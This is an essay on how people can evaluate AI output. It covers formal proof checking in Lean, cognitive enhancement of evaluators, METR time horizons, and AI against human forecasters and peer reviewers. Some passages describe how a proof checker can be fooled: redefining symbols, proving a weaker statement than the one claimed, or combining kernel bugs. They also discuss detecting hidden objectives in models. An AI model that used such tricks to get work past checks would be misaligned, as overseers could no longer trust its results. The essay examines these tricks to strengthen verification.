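In 2003, Hales announced a project to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The result, described in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), used two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle. A computer can check the main argument in about five hours, apart from three large calculations that the team handled separately. But writing the formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Hardly anyone could put in that much work to replace referees with a proof checker.

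AI has since removed most of the labor of writing formal proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof is too long for a person to read, but no one has to, because a program with fixed rules checks whether it is valid. Formal proof is a rare case where evaluators can keep up with much longer outputs without working longer.

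### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematicians' favourite proof checker is Lean. Checking an AI-written proof with it involves four steps.

1. A person writes the theorem in Lean's language, using definitions from an existing library or adding new ones.
2. The AI supplies the proof. Lean's kernel, a small program that applies the rules of logic, accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems.
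3. The person runs a command that lists the axioms the proof relies on. If anything appears besides Lean's three standard axioms, the AI may have left a gap or assumed something it should have proved.
4. A tool called comparator confirms that the AI has proved the person's original statement, with the same definitions, and runs the proof through several independently written kernels.

The fourth step guards against deliberate tricks, such as changing what a symbol means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

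Checking a proof in Lean does not show that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement and somebody would soon ask why. A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the author had excluded zero but written "n = 4" instead of "n is at least 3", Lean would accept Fermat's own seventeenth-century proof of that case, and the file might still be called "Fermat's Last Theorem".

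The formally checked statement often differs from the headline claim. OpenAI released several hundred AI-written mathematics papers in the autumn of 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena Project found that in about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that the code did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

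Reading the statement is usually much quicker than reading the proof. For one set of results described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader checks twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. But a statement can depend on long definitions. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code that Lean's main library doesn't yet contain. An error in any of them could change what the statement means.

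### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches. The task is to determine whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. With n switches, there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double the work.

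*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found its algorithm without human input. Both companies' papers give a running time whose exponent grows like n × log log n ÷ √(log n). The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work.

Both refutations came with Lean proofs, but people had to compare three things themselves, the first of which was the running time. OpenAI's Lean proof has (log log n)² where the paper has log log n, so the proven algorithm is slightly slower. It still refutes the hypothesis, because the exponent divided by n also shrinks to zero, but someone had to notice the difference and check that it was harmless.

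Someone also had to read the formal definitions of 3-SAT and of the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. At Anthropic, AI models made that comparison, and some of them were copies of the models that had written the Lean proof. Copies of one model are likely to misread a definition in the same way, so a comparison by an outside person would have added more assurance.

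The third matter was that the Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers refer to something closer to an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, another volunteer, noticed that the link between the two was informal, and within two weeks he reported checks that made it formal for both proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had meanwhile posted simpler versions for people to follow.

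All this took a few volunteers a few days or weeks, while the Kepler referees spent four years. But the Lean proofs show only that the mathematical result is correct. A company can't use them to find out whether the new algorithm would speed up its scheduling software, because an algorithm can be faster for astronomically large inputs and still be slower on every problem anyone actually has.

### Errors in the checker itself

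Proof checkers can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that a second checker, nanoda, also accepted it because of a different bug. Lean's developers fixed their bug within an hour of the report, and the latest version of nanoda had already been free of its bug for a week.

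Two independently written proof checkers should rarely fail on the same proof by accident. But someone searching for an invalid proof that both accept can combine a bug in one with a bug in the other, so a low correlation between their errors protects less against deliberate attacks than against accidental failures. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, reports that its author knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that the first missed.

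Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. An AI wrote it under close human supervision. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), con-leche's creator, Joachim Breitner, recounts how people used it to recheck an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. For now, an evaluator who runs several up-to-date checkers would probably do better to spend her time examining the theorem's statement than worrying about the kernel.

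### What can be specified

A task suits a proof checker if someone can write down, before seeing the output, a condition that every good output meets and every bad one fails. Much of mathematics qualifies, as do sorting programs and many parts of encryption software. Ordinary software often does not qualify, because nobody has written down precisely what it should do.

Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, has no exact written definition. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from Python's main implementation into Lean, a language made for proofs, test each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and prove theorems about the copies. The work has produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. But it covers only 16% of the code, and where the manual doesn't specify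 what should happen, a person still has to decide whether odd behaviour is a bug. *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (Leangineering, 2026) describes a whole web application written in Lean. Test suites still defined what the application should do, and only a few of its properties were proved.

| Output | What a team can specify | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorem | the whole statement | whether it says what was meant, and whether it matters |
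| Sorting program | the whole requirement | whether it is fast enough to be useful |
| Web application | tests, plus proofs of a few properties | design, and anything the tests leave out |
| Medical answer | criteria in a scoring guide | whether the criteria fit this patient |
| Claim that a model has no hidden objective | the code and statistics of each experiment | whether the experiments measure the objective at all |

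For outputs in the first two rows, evaluators should write the specification before asking for the work, so that the AI's solution can't influence what they require. A colleague who sees only the formal version can then explain in plain words what it requires, which will reveal any difference from what the evaluators intended. The team can also plant flaws in specifications to test whether a reader notices them. If she approves a formal statement with one condition removed, she would probably also have approved a theorem that was too weak.

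The last row is out of reach because nobody has a formal definition of a hidden objective, not because the work is too long or difficult. A developer could invent a definition and prove that a model satisfies it, but evaluators would then have to judge whether the definition covers what they fear, which is as hard as the original judgment.

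## Enhancing the evaluators' own cognition

When nobody can specify what a good output must do, the quality of an evaluation depends on how well the evaluator thinks. Cognitive enhancement aims to improve thinking in general instead of skill at one job. The methods available today, mainly stimulants and schooling, have small effects. Advocates expect far more from genetic engineering and brain implants, but no one has yet made a healthy adult more intelligent with either. The genetic method closest to use would only help people who haven't been born.

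### Stimulants

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. Some healthy people take these drugs to study or work. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies that compared a single dose with a placebo in adults who were not short of sleep. The table gives the differences between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as moderate.

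| Drug | All tests (95% interval) | Abilities that clearly improved |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | updating working memory, 0.28 |
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | recall, 0.43; sustained attention, 0.42; inhibitory control, 0.27 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | none |

Whether dextroamphetamine works seems to be an open question. Roberts and colleagues concluded that it doesn't, but its average effect is the same as methylphenidate's, only with more uncertainty. The true effects of all three drugs may be smaller than the analysis found, because another 22 papers lacked the figures needed to include them, and many of those had found no effect.

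The drugs' effect on sustained attention is the most promising result for evaluators, because reviewers become less effective after about an hour. But laboratory tests of attention are much simpler than following an argument, and the drugs did less well on harder tasks.

*Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke et al., 2017) tested 39 male players against a chess program matched to their strength. On each of four days, every player took one of the drugs or a placebo and played twenty 15-minute games. All three drugs made the players slower, with games taking them about 9 minutes 13 seconds, compared with 7 minutes 17 seconds on the placebo, according to Learning and the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin*. They therefore ran out of time more often, and over all 3,059 games the drugs did not improve their results.

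In a chess study, players did better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo when the researchers excluded the 183 games lost on time. Inverse's *Even Chess Leagues Have to Deal With Performance-Enhancing Drugs* reports gains of 15% and 13%. Caffeine did not help even with those games excluded, according to Mainz University Medical Center's *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess*. Excluding them overstates the drugs' benefit, because the drugs caused many of the losses. The researchers thought that players had become more willing to keep thinking, not better at thinking in a given time. A team can get much the same benefit by giving evaluators longer deadlines.

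The other experiment was less encouraging. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people the knapsack problem, in which they choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each person attempted eight problems twice on each of the three prescription drugs and twice on a placebo, with up to four minutes per attempt.

On the drugs, people found the best solution about as often as with the placebo, but the average value they packed fell slightly. They also worked harder. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer per attempt and moved about six more items in or out. They spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Each move gained less value because their choices were more random. A code reviewer on these drugs might similarly open more files but choose them less sensibly.

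The effect also differed between people. Those who gained the most value per move on the placebo tended to be below average on the drugs, with a correlation of −0.43 for methylphenidate and −0.55 for modafinil. If this holds for evaluation, the drugs could do the most harm to a team that has picked good evaluators. A study of forty people solving puzzles can't establish that, but the result makes it hard to argue that the modest gains on simple tests carry over to difficult work.

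Employers should not ask staff to take prescription drugs for gains like these, and methylphenidate carries a high risk of abuse. *Doping in chess*, a German review, reports that stimulants have larger effects on tired people, and that higher doses of caffeine work about as well as the prescription drugs. *Pills or Push-Ups?* found methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine no more effective than computer training, exercise or sleep. It is therefore more sensible to let evaluators rest and to supply coffee.

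### Brain training and electrical stimulation

Brain training makes people better at the exercises they practise, but the improvement rarely transfers to other tasks, as an evaluator would need it to. The student who learned to repeat 79 digits could still repeat only about six letters. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported that 11,430 people who trained online for six weeks improved on every exercise, but not on untrained tests, even closely related ones. A 2016 review of working-memory training by Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found no convincing improvement in reasoning when the comparison group had also done some kind of training.

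The evidence for electrical stimulation is no better. The most common form sends a weak current through the scalp while someone works on a task. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled the results of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on cognition, though other researchers criticised how they combined the studies. The equipment is also imprecise, because it stimulates large sections of the brain in only a few ways, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who promotes research on making people more intelligent, points out in his *FAQ* on weaker methods.

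An evaluator with ten spare hours would do better to practise finding planted flaws. That practice may not transfer widely either, but it doesn't need to, because it closely resembles her work.

### What a year of education adds

Schooling has the best evidence of any method for raising intelligence. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (2018), by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, combined data on more than 600,000 people and found a gain of about 1 to 5 IQ points per additional year. Some of the studies were natural experiments. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas. A comparison of those areas showed a gain of 3.7 points per additional year among young men, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*.

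The gains are much smaller for the education evaluators might still get. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated gains of 5.2 IQ points for starting school a year earlier, 2.1 for an extra year of compulsory schooling and 1.2 for a year of higher education. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024), Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues argue that even the last figure is too high. Studies of higher education compare people who had the same IQ score as children, but such scores are imprecise. If two ten-year-olds both score 110 but one was having a bad day, that child is more able, is more likely to go to university, and would probably score higher as an adult even without going. Researchers usually attribute the difference to university. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this in British data, the estimated gain fell to 0.4 points per year.

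It is also unclear how much these gains reflect general ability rather than particular skills that help on IQ tests. A team that pays for a year of study should therefore do so for the subject knowledge, which made a large difference on GPQA.

### From IQ points to better verdicts

No experiment has raised evaluators' IQ and then measured their verdicts, but a rough conversion is possible. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If r is the correlation between ability and accuracy, then

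gain in accuracy = (IQ points gained ÷ 15) × r

with accuracy measured in standard deviations of the differences between evaluators. Five IQ points are a third of a standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.25, close to the 0.22 found among the tournament forecasters, accuracy rises by about 0.08 standard deviations. That would move an average evaluator from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

If evaluators' d′ scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the gain in d′ would be about 0.04, and someone who caught 70% of flaws would catch 71% with the same rate of false alarms. The estimated gain from a single day of training was 0.1 to 0.4.

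The conversion treats a correlation as a cause. Able people may be more accurate partly because they have studied more or enjoy hard problems, and a drug would not give anyone those advantages. But the forecasters were all fairly able, which tends to make the correlation look weaker than it would in a more varied group. The conversion could therefore overstate or understate the effect, but the true effect would have to be several times larger than estimated before five IQ points mattered much.

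A team can also gain those points by hiring. If applicants varied as much as the general population and a test measured their ability perfectly, the better of two applicants would be about 8 points above average. Real applicants are more alike and real tests are less exact, but even half that gain would match several years of higher education, and the team would have it within weeks.

### Selecting embryos

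Embryo selection applies the same arithmetic before birth. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and reads their DNA. A computer adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score for each embryo, and the parents choose which one to implant. If they choose the highest score for intelligence, the expected gain in IQ points is roughly

i × r × 15 ÷ √2

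Here i is how many standard deviations the best embryo is likely to be above the embryos' average, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. For ten embryos i is 1.54, and for five it is 1.16. Dividing by √2 accounts for siblings differing less genetically than strangers do.

Gwern calculated in *Embryo selection* that selecting from ten embryos with the best genetic score available in 2016 would gain about 3 IQ points, and that scores based on common variants could gain at most 9. Scores have since improved, and one that explains 12% of the variation in IQ (r = 0.35) would gain nearly 6 points.

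The main dispute is about r. Researchers usually build these scores by comparing people from different families, so some variants may be linked to IQ only because they are more common in families that provide better schooling. Such variants can't help parents choose between their own embryos, who would all grow up in the same home. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* therefore bases the expected gain on accuracy within families, and describes selection for continuous traits as being of limited use. If r were 0.25 among siblings instead of 0.35, the gain from ten embryos would fall to about 4 points. Developers of newer commercial scores estimate that r within families is about 0.45, after correcting for errors in the IQ tests, which would mean a gain of about 7 points.

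Parents can already buy such predictions from Nucleus Genomics, which offers them for intelligence, height and about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (December 2026). Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the best embryo would gain only about 7 points on average over choosing at random. Many couples also have fewer than ten usable embryos, and the chosen one may not lead to a birth.

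Even the optimistic gain would not help today's evaluators. A child born in 2028 will turn 25 in 2053, and by the conversion above, a 7-point gain would then make her about 0.12 standard deviations more accurate.

### Editing adult brains and adding connections

Enhancing adults would avoid most of that wait. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, considers editing adult brain cells to add gene variants linked to higher IQ. He puts the optimistic limit at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points, but this is one advocate's guess, since nobody has tried it in people. The same edits might achieve far more in an embryo, because an adult brain has already developed, many of the relevant genes are no longer active, and the edits would not reach every cell. Getting the editing molecules into the brain is also difficult, and they can damage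 DNA.

Brain-computer interfaces exist, but developers are building them to help people with conditions such as paralysis and blindness. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes. Benson-Tilsen thinks a large improvement in problem-solving would need more than a million connections, probably between parts of the brain that don't normally communicate directly. Present implants have fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Reaching a million would take two tenfold increases, and he expects each could take several years. One researcher who commented on his survey was more hopeful, arguing that experiments had so far stayed in the areas of the brain least relevant to intelligence.

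It isn't clear how such an implant would help an evaluator. Connecting her brain to a computer would let her look things up faster, but typing speed didn't limit the people who spent 20 minutes researching answers online.

| Method | Effect on ability | Gain in accuracy, if r is 0.25 | Evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant, one dose | 0.12 to 0.21 SD | 0.03 to 0.05 SD | many small trials, contradicted on a harder task | hours |
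| A year of higher education | 0.4 to 1.2 IQ points | 0.01 to 0.02 SD | comparisons without randomisation | 1 year |
| Embryo selection, best of ten | 3 to 7 IQ points | 0.05 to 0.12 SD | calculated from genetic scores | 25 years or more |
| Gene editing in adults | up to 30 to 45 IQ points | up to 0.5 to 0.75 SD | none in people | unknown, perhaps decades |
| Brain interfaces | unknown | unknown | none for this purpose | unknown, perhaps decades |

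The row for stimulants is generous, because it treats a better score on a few laboratory tests as a rise in general ability.

### The case for amplification during a halt

Some people who worry about AI want to enhance human cognition much further than these methods currently can. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

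They believe that alignment, the problem of making a superintelligent AI want what people want, is solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely seems right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely thought they were close to making gold. Unlike the alchemists' mistake, a mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone. In a passage quoted in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, Yudkowsky expects that even with a hundred years, ordinary researchers would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution".

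Yudkowsky and Soares argue that handing the problem to AI doesn't avoid this difficulty, because people would still have to judge the AI's proposal. More intelligent people might be able to judge it. They imagine researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann who notice when they are rationalising, and who expect an idea to work only when it does. Such people would also have ordinary human motives, which nobody knows how to guarantee in an AI.

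They say this requires stopping the development of more powerful AI first. Amplification is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because even enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race. They are also unsure whether amplification would work, and they want governments to explore other options during a halt.

Benson-Tilsen wants there to be many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that fewer than one person in a hundred billion would reach by chance. He would prefer to make each baby from a cell with a very large number of favourable genetic variants. Selecting repeatedly among cells could in theory raise the polygenic score by ten standard deviations. With a score that explains 12% of the variation in intelligence, he expects at least a third of that increase to carry over to intelligence itself, a gain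 of 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to reset the chemical marks on such a cell's DNA so that it develops into a healthy child.

### Objections to amplification

A gain of 50 IQ points would be extraordinary, but it would take an average person only about halfway to Benson-Tilsen's goal. The calculation also assumes that the effects of thousands of genetic variants keep adding up in combinations no human has ever had, which nobody can check in advance. It is also uncertain how much a higher IQ would improve judgment. If IQ and accuracy have a correlation of 0.25, 50 points would move an average evaluator to about the 80th percentile for accuracy, still far from never being fooled. The advocates' case depends on the benefits rising steeply at the top of the IQ scale. Benson-Tilsen says that going from an IQ of 130 to 160 is worth much more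 than going from 100 to 130, but he marks the claim as needing a citation.

The delay is an even bigger problem. A commenter on *New cause area* notes that a child born today won't be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen accepts in his *FAQ* on timing that genetic engineering of embryos would be "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence, a system with flexible reasoning like a human's, arrived within 15 years, but he replies that nobody can be sure it will. Suppose it has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and amplification would eventually make the world safe. Reaching that point in 40 years instead of 50 would avert disaster in about 5% of cases (0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰), which is a large benefit for a neglected field. If the chance is 10% each year, the figure is 1%.

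The arithmetic is right, but under the same assumptions the plan depends heavily on a halt. If the chance of such a system arriving is 5% a year, there is a 75% chance that it arrives before a child born in 2028 turns 25. At 10% a year, the chance is 94%. Methods for adults may not be much faster. Benson-Tilsen expects them to take decades without a huge project, because each experiment could last months or years and there is no large body of data on what makes an adult brain more intelligent.

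Amplification might also make AI more dangerous by speeding up AI research, an objection Benson-Tilsen raises to his own proposal in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Work on fundamentally new kinds of AI depends heavily on difficult ideas, so it would benefit greatly from more intelligent people, and AI companies could pay to recruit them. Regulation depends more on explaining, persuading and negotiating, which extra intelligence might speed up less.

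His main answer, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), is that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were ideal. The first claim is less obvious than he suggests, since less intelligent people would also build dangerous AI more slowly. His better argument is that preventing harm takes more foresight than causing it, because developers can try again whenever an AI system fails to work, but people may get only one chance to make a superintelligent system safe. A halt would weaken the objection further if it also covered small research groups, which are harder to find than large data centres.

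The risks to the children are harder to justify. Unlike an adult, an embryo can't volunteer for an experimental treatment, and a mistake in editing its DNA could affect every cell in its body. Choosing among parents' existing embryos is safer than editing them, but it raises questions of fairness. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that the companies pressure parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life.

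Benson-Tilsen responds that amplification should be open to everyone, partly because limiting it to people of good character would be neither fair nor practical. That answers some of the concern about privilege, but it means evaluators could not keep the extra ability to themselves, and the people building the systems they judge would have it too.

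## How fast the evaluated systems improve

Most ways of improving evaluators produce a one-time gain, so a team needs to know how quickly better AI systems will offset it. The usual measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which covers mainly software work. In direct comparisons, AI systems have roughly caught up with people at forecasting and probably moved ahead of them at reviewing papers. People still seem better at some judgment calls, such as deciding which safety research is worth doing.

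### How METR measures the time horizon

METR measures how long each task takes a person by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and software scores the results.

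For each agent, METR fits the curve

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. A more able agent has a higher α, and β is how steeply its odds fall as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the t at which p is 50%, which works out as 2^(α/β).

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. If its odds of success halved each time task length doubled, it would succeed on 67% of tasks that take a person 160 minutes and 80% of those that take 80 minutes. These task lengths measure difficulty by how long a person takes, and agents usually finish several times faster.

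METR has published several estimates of how quickly the best systems double their horizon.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The table does not show steady acceleration. In January, METR's trend for all models since 2019 still had a doubling time of 7 months, and the shorter figures come from leaving out the older models. The new tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023, which was 5.4 months on the previous set of tasks and 4.3 months on the new one.

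For planning, 3.6 months is a sensible central figure, and 3 to 5 months is a plausible range. It could shorten if AI speeds up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a heavily redacted METR study estimated that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

### How far to trust the trend

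The human times for long tasks are the weakest data, and the newest systems' scores depend on them most. In January, METR had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the other times. In May 2026 it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and the November update added much longer ones.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double, but the growth rate would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling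 time could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to more able people. The times for those tasks would then be too short, and the true growth would be faster than it appears.

A doubling also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's leading systems passed 30 minutes long ago, so this affects estimates of past progress more than estimates of the current rate.

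The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that software can score. None involves interacting with another person, although METR (2026) notes that most projects lasting months require collaboration. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it.

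OpenAI has published figures on its own research staff's tasks, which are messier. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. The odds of success therefore rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.9. If the odds halve with each doubling of task length, as in the example above, the task length that agents can handle at a given success rate doubled about one and a half times, or once every 4.6 months. The true figure depends on how steeply the odds fall with task length, and this estimate would understate progress if staff handed over harder tasks as the agents improved.

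The commentator Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from such data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, both at 80% reliability. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. He also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The gap in length is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job that a company can safely delegate. The slower growth matters more for the doubling time, but that finding covers only four months.

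For evaluators, the main limitation is that METR measures how hard tasks are to do, not how hard the results are to check. An agent might speed up a program, doing work that would take a human forty hours, and a reviewer could confirm the improvement in ten minutes by running the tests. But forty hours of research on whether a model is scheming could take longer to check than to produce. So when the horizon doubles, the work of checking may hardly change if the outputs can be tested, but more than double if they require judgment.

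### Forecasting

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because people and AI systems can answer the same questions and reality supplies the reference answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of AI bots competes against a team of professionals. On each question, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. A negative average means that the professionals did better. The last column of the table shows what each average would mean on a question where the professionals had given the actual outcome a 70% chance.

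| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if professionals said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

Metaculus titled its report on the spring tournament *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026), which is a fair summary. The summer gap is so small that it could easily be due to chance. Within about a year, the bots closed almost all of a clear gap with professional forecasters.

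The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar result with ForecastBench, a test that uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best AI model had 0.101. The scale runs from 0 to 1, lower is better, and these scores allow for the difficulty of the questions. Someone who was always 91% sure and right 91% of the time would score about the same as the superforecasters. The equivalent figure for the model is about 89%.

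The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap of 0.020 in about 15 months. Nine months later, in July 2026, the institute reported that they had closed it.

The forecasting company Good Judgment objects that the human baseline dates from 2024. The superforecasters answered one set of questions that year, and each new model answers different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. People might also do better now, with two more years of practice and better tools. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, where people and models answer the same questions in the same season. Since the two comparisons agree, models are probably about as good as expert forecasters on questions of this kind.

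A safety team can therefore no longer assume that a skilled human forecaster will estimate probabilities more accurately than a model, such as the probability that outside testers will break a safeguard within a month. A human forecast can still add information if the person and the model make different mistakes.

### Reviewing research papers

Reviewing a paper is closer to what evaluators do. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) tried to give human reviewers every advantage. They used 124 manuscripts submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to read a draft closely and suggest improvements before the author sends it to a journal. The experts wrote 134 reviews between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

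Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each manuscript twice, first with only the instructions that the experts had received, and then with a prompt written for the task and access to web search. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared each human review with an AI review without being told which was which. It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

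Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one in every pair. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that when GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript, it preferred the AI review overall in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never consistently preferred the human one. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources.

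An AI judge might favor AI reviews for their style. King and Worthington therefore had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and separately compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their lead in both comparisons, according to Turner. But rewriting changes only the style. Two models may also give weight to the same things in a paper, an objection that Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, takes from other researchers. If Claude and GPT-5.5 both give more weight to missing robustness checks than to a dull research question, GPT-5.5 will prefer Claude's review however it is worded.

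Human judgments address that objection better. Three former journal editors each compared ten randomly chosen pairs, and they picked the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The 95% interval would be about 70% to 95% if the judgments were independent, but the true uncertainty is greater because the editors all judged the same ten papers.

Li doubts that the editors read the papers closely enough to judge the scientific depth of the reviews. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) cites critics who suspect that the editors were also not experts in the papers' fields. Such an editor can tell whether a review is clear and thorough but may not notice that its main objection is wrong. The critics also complain that nearly all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington say the collection includes purely qualitative studies.

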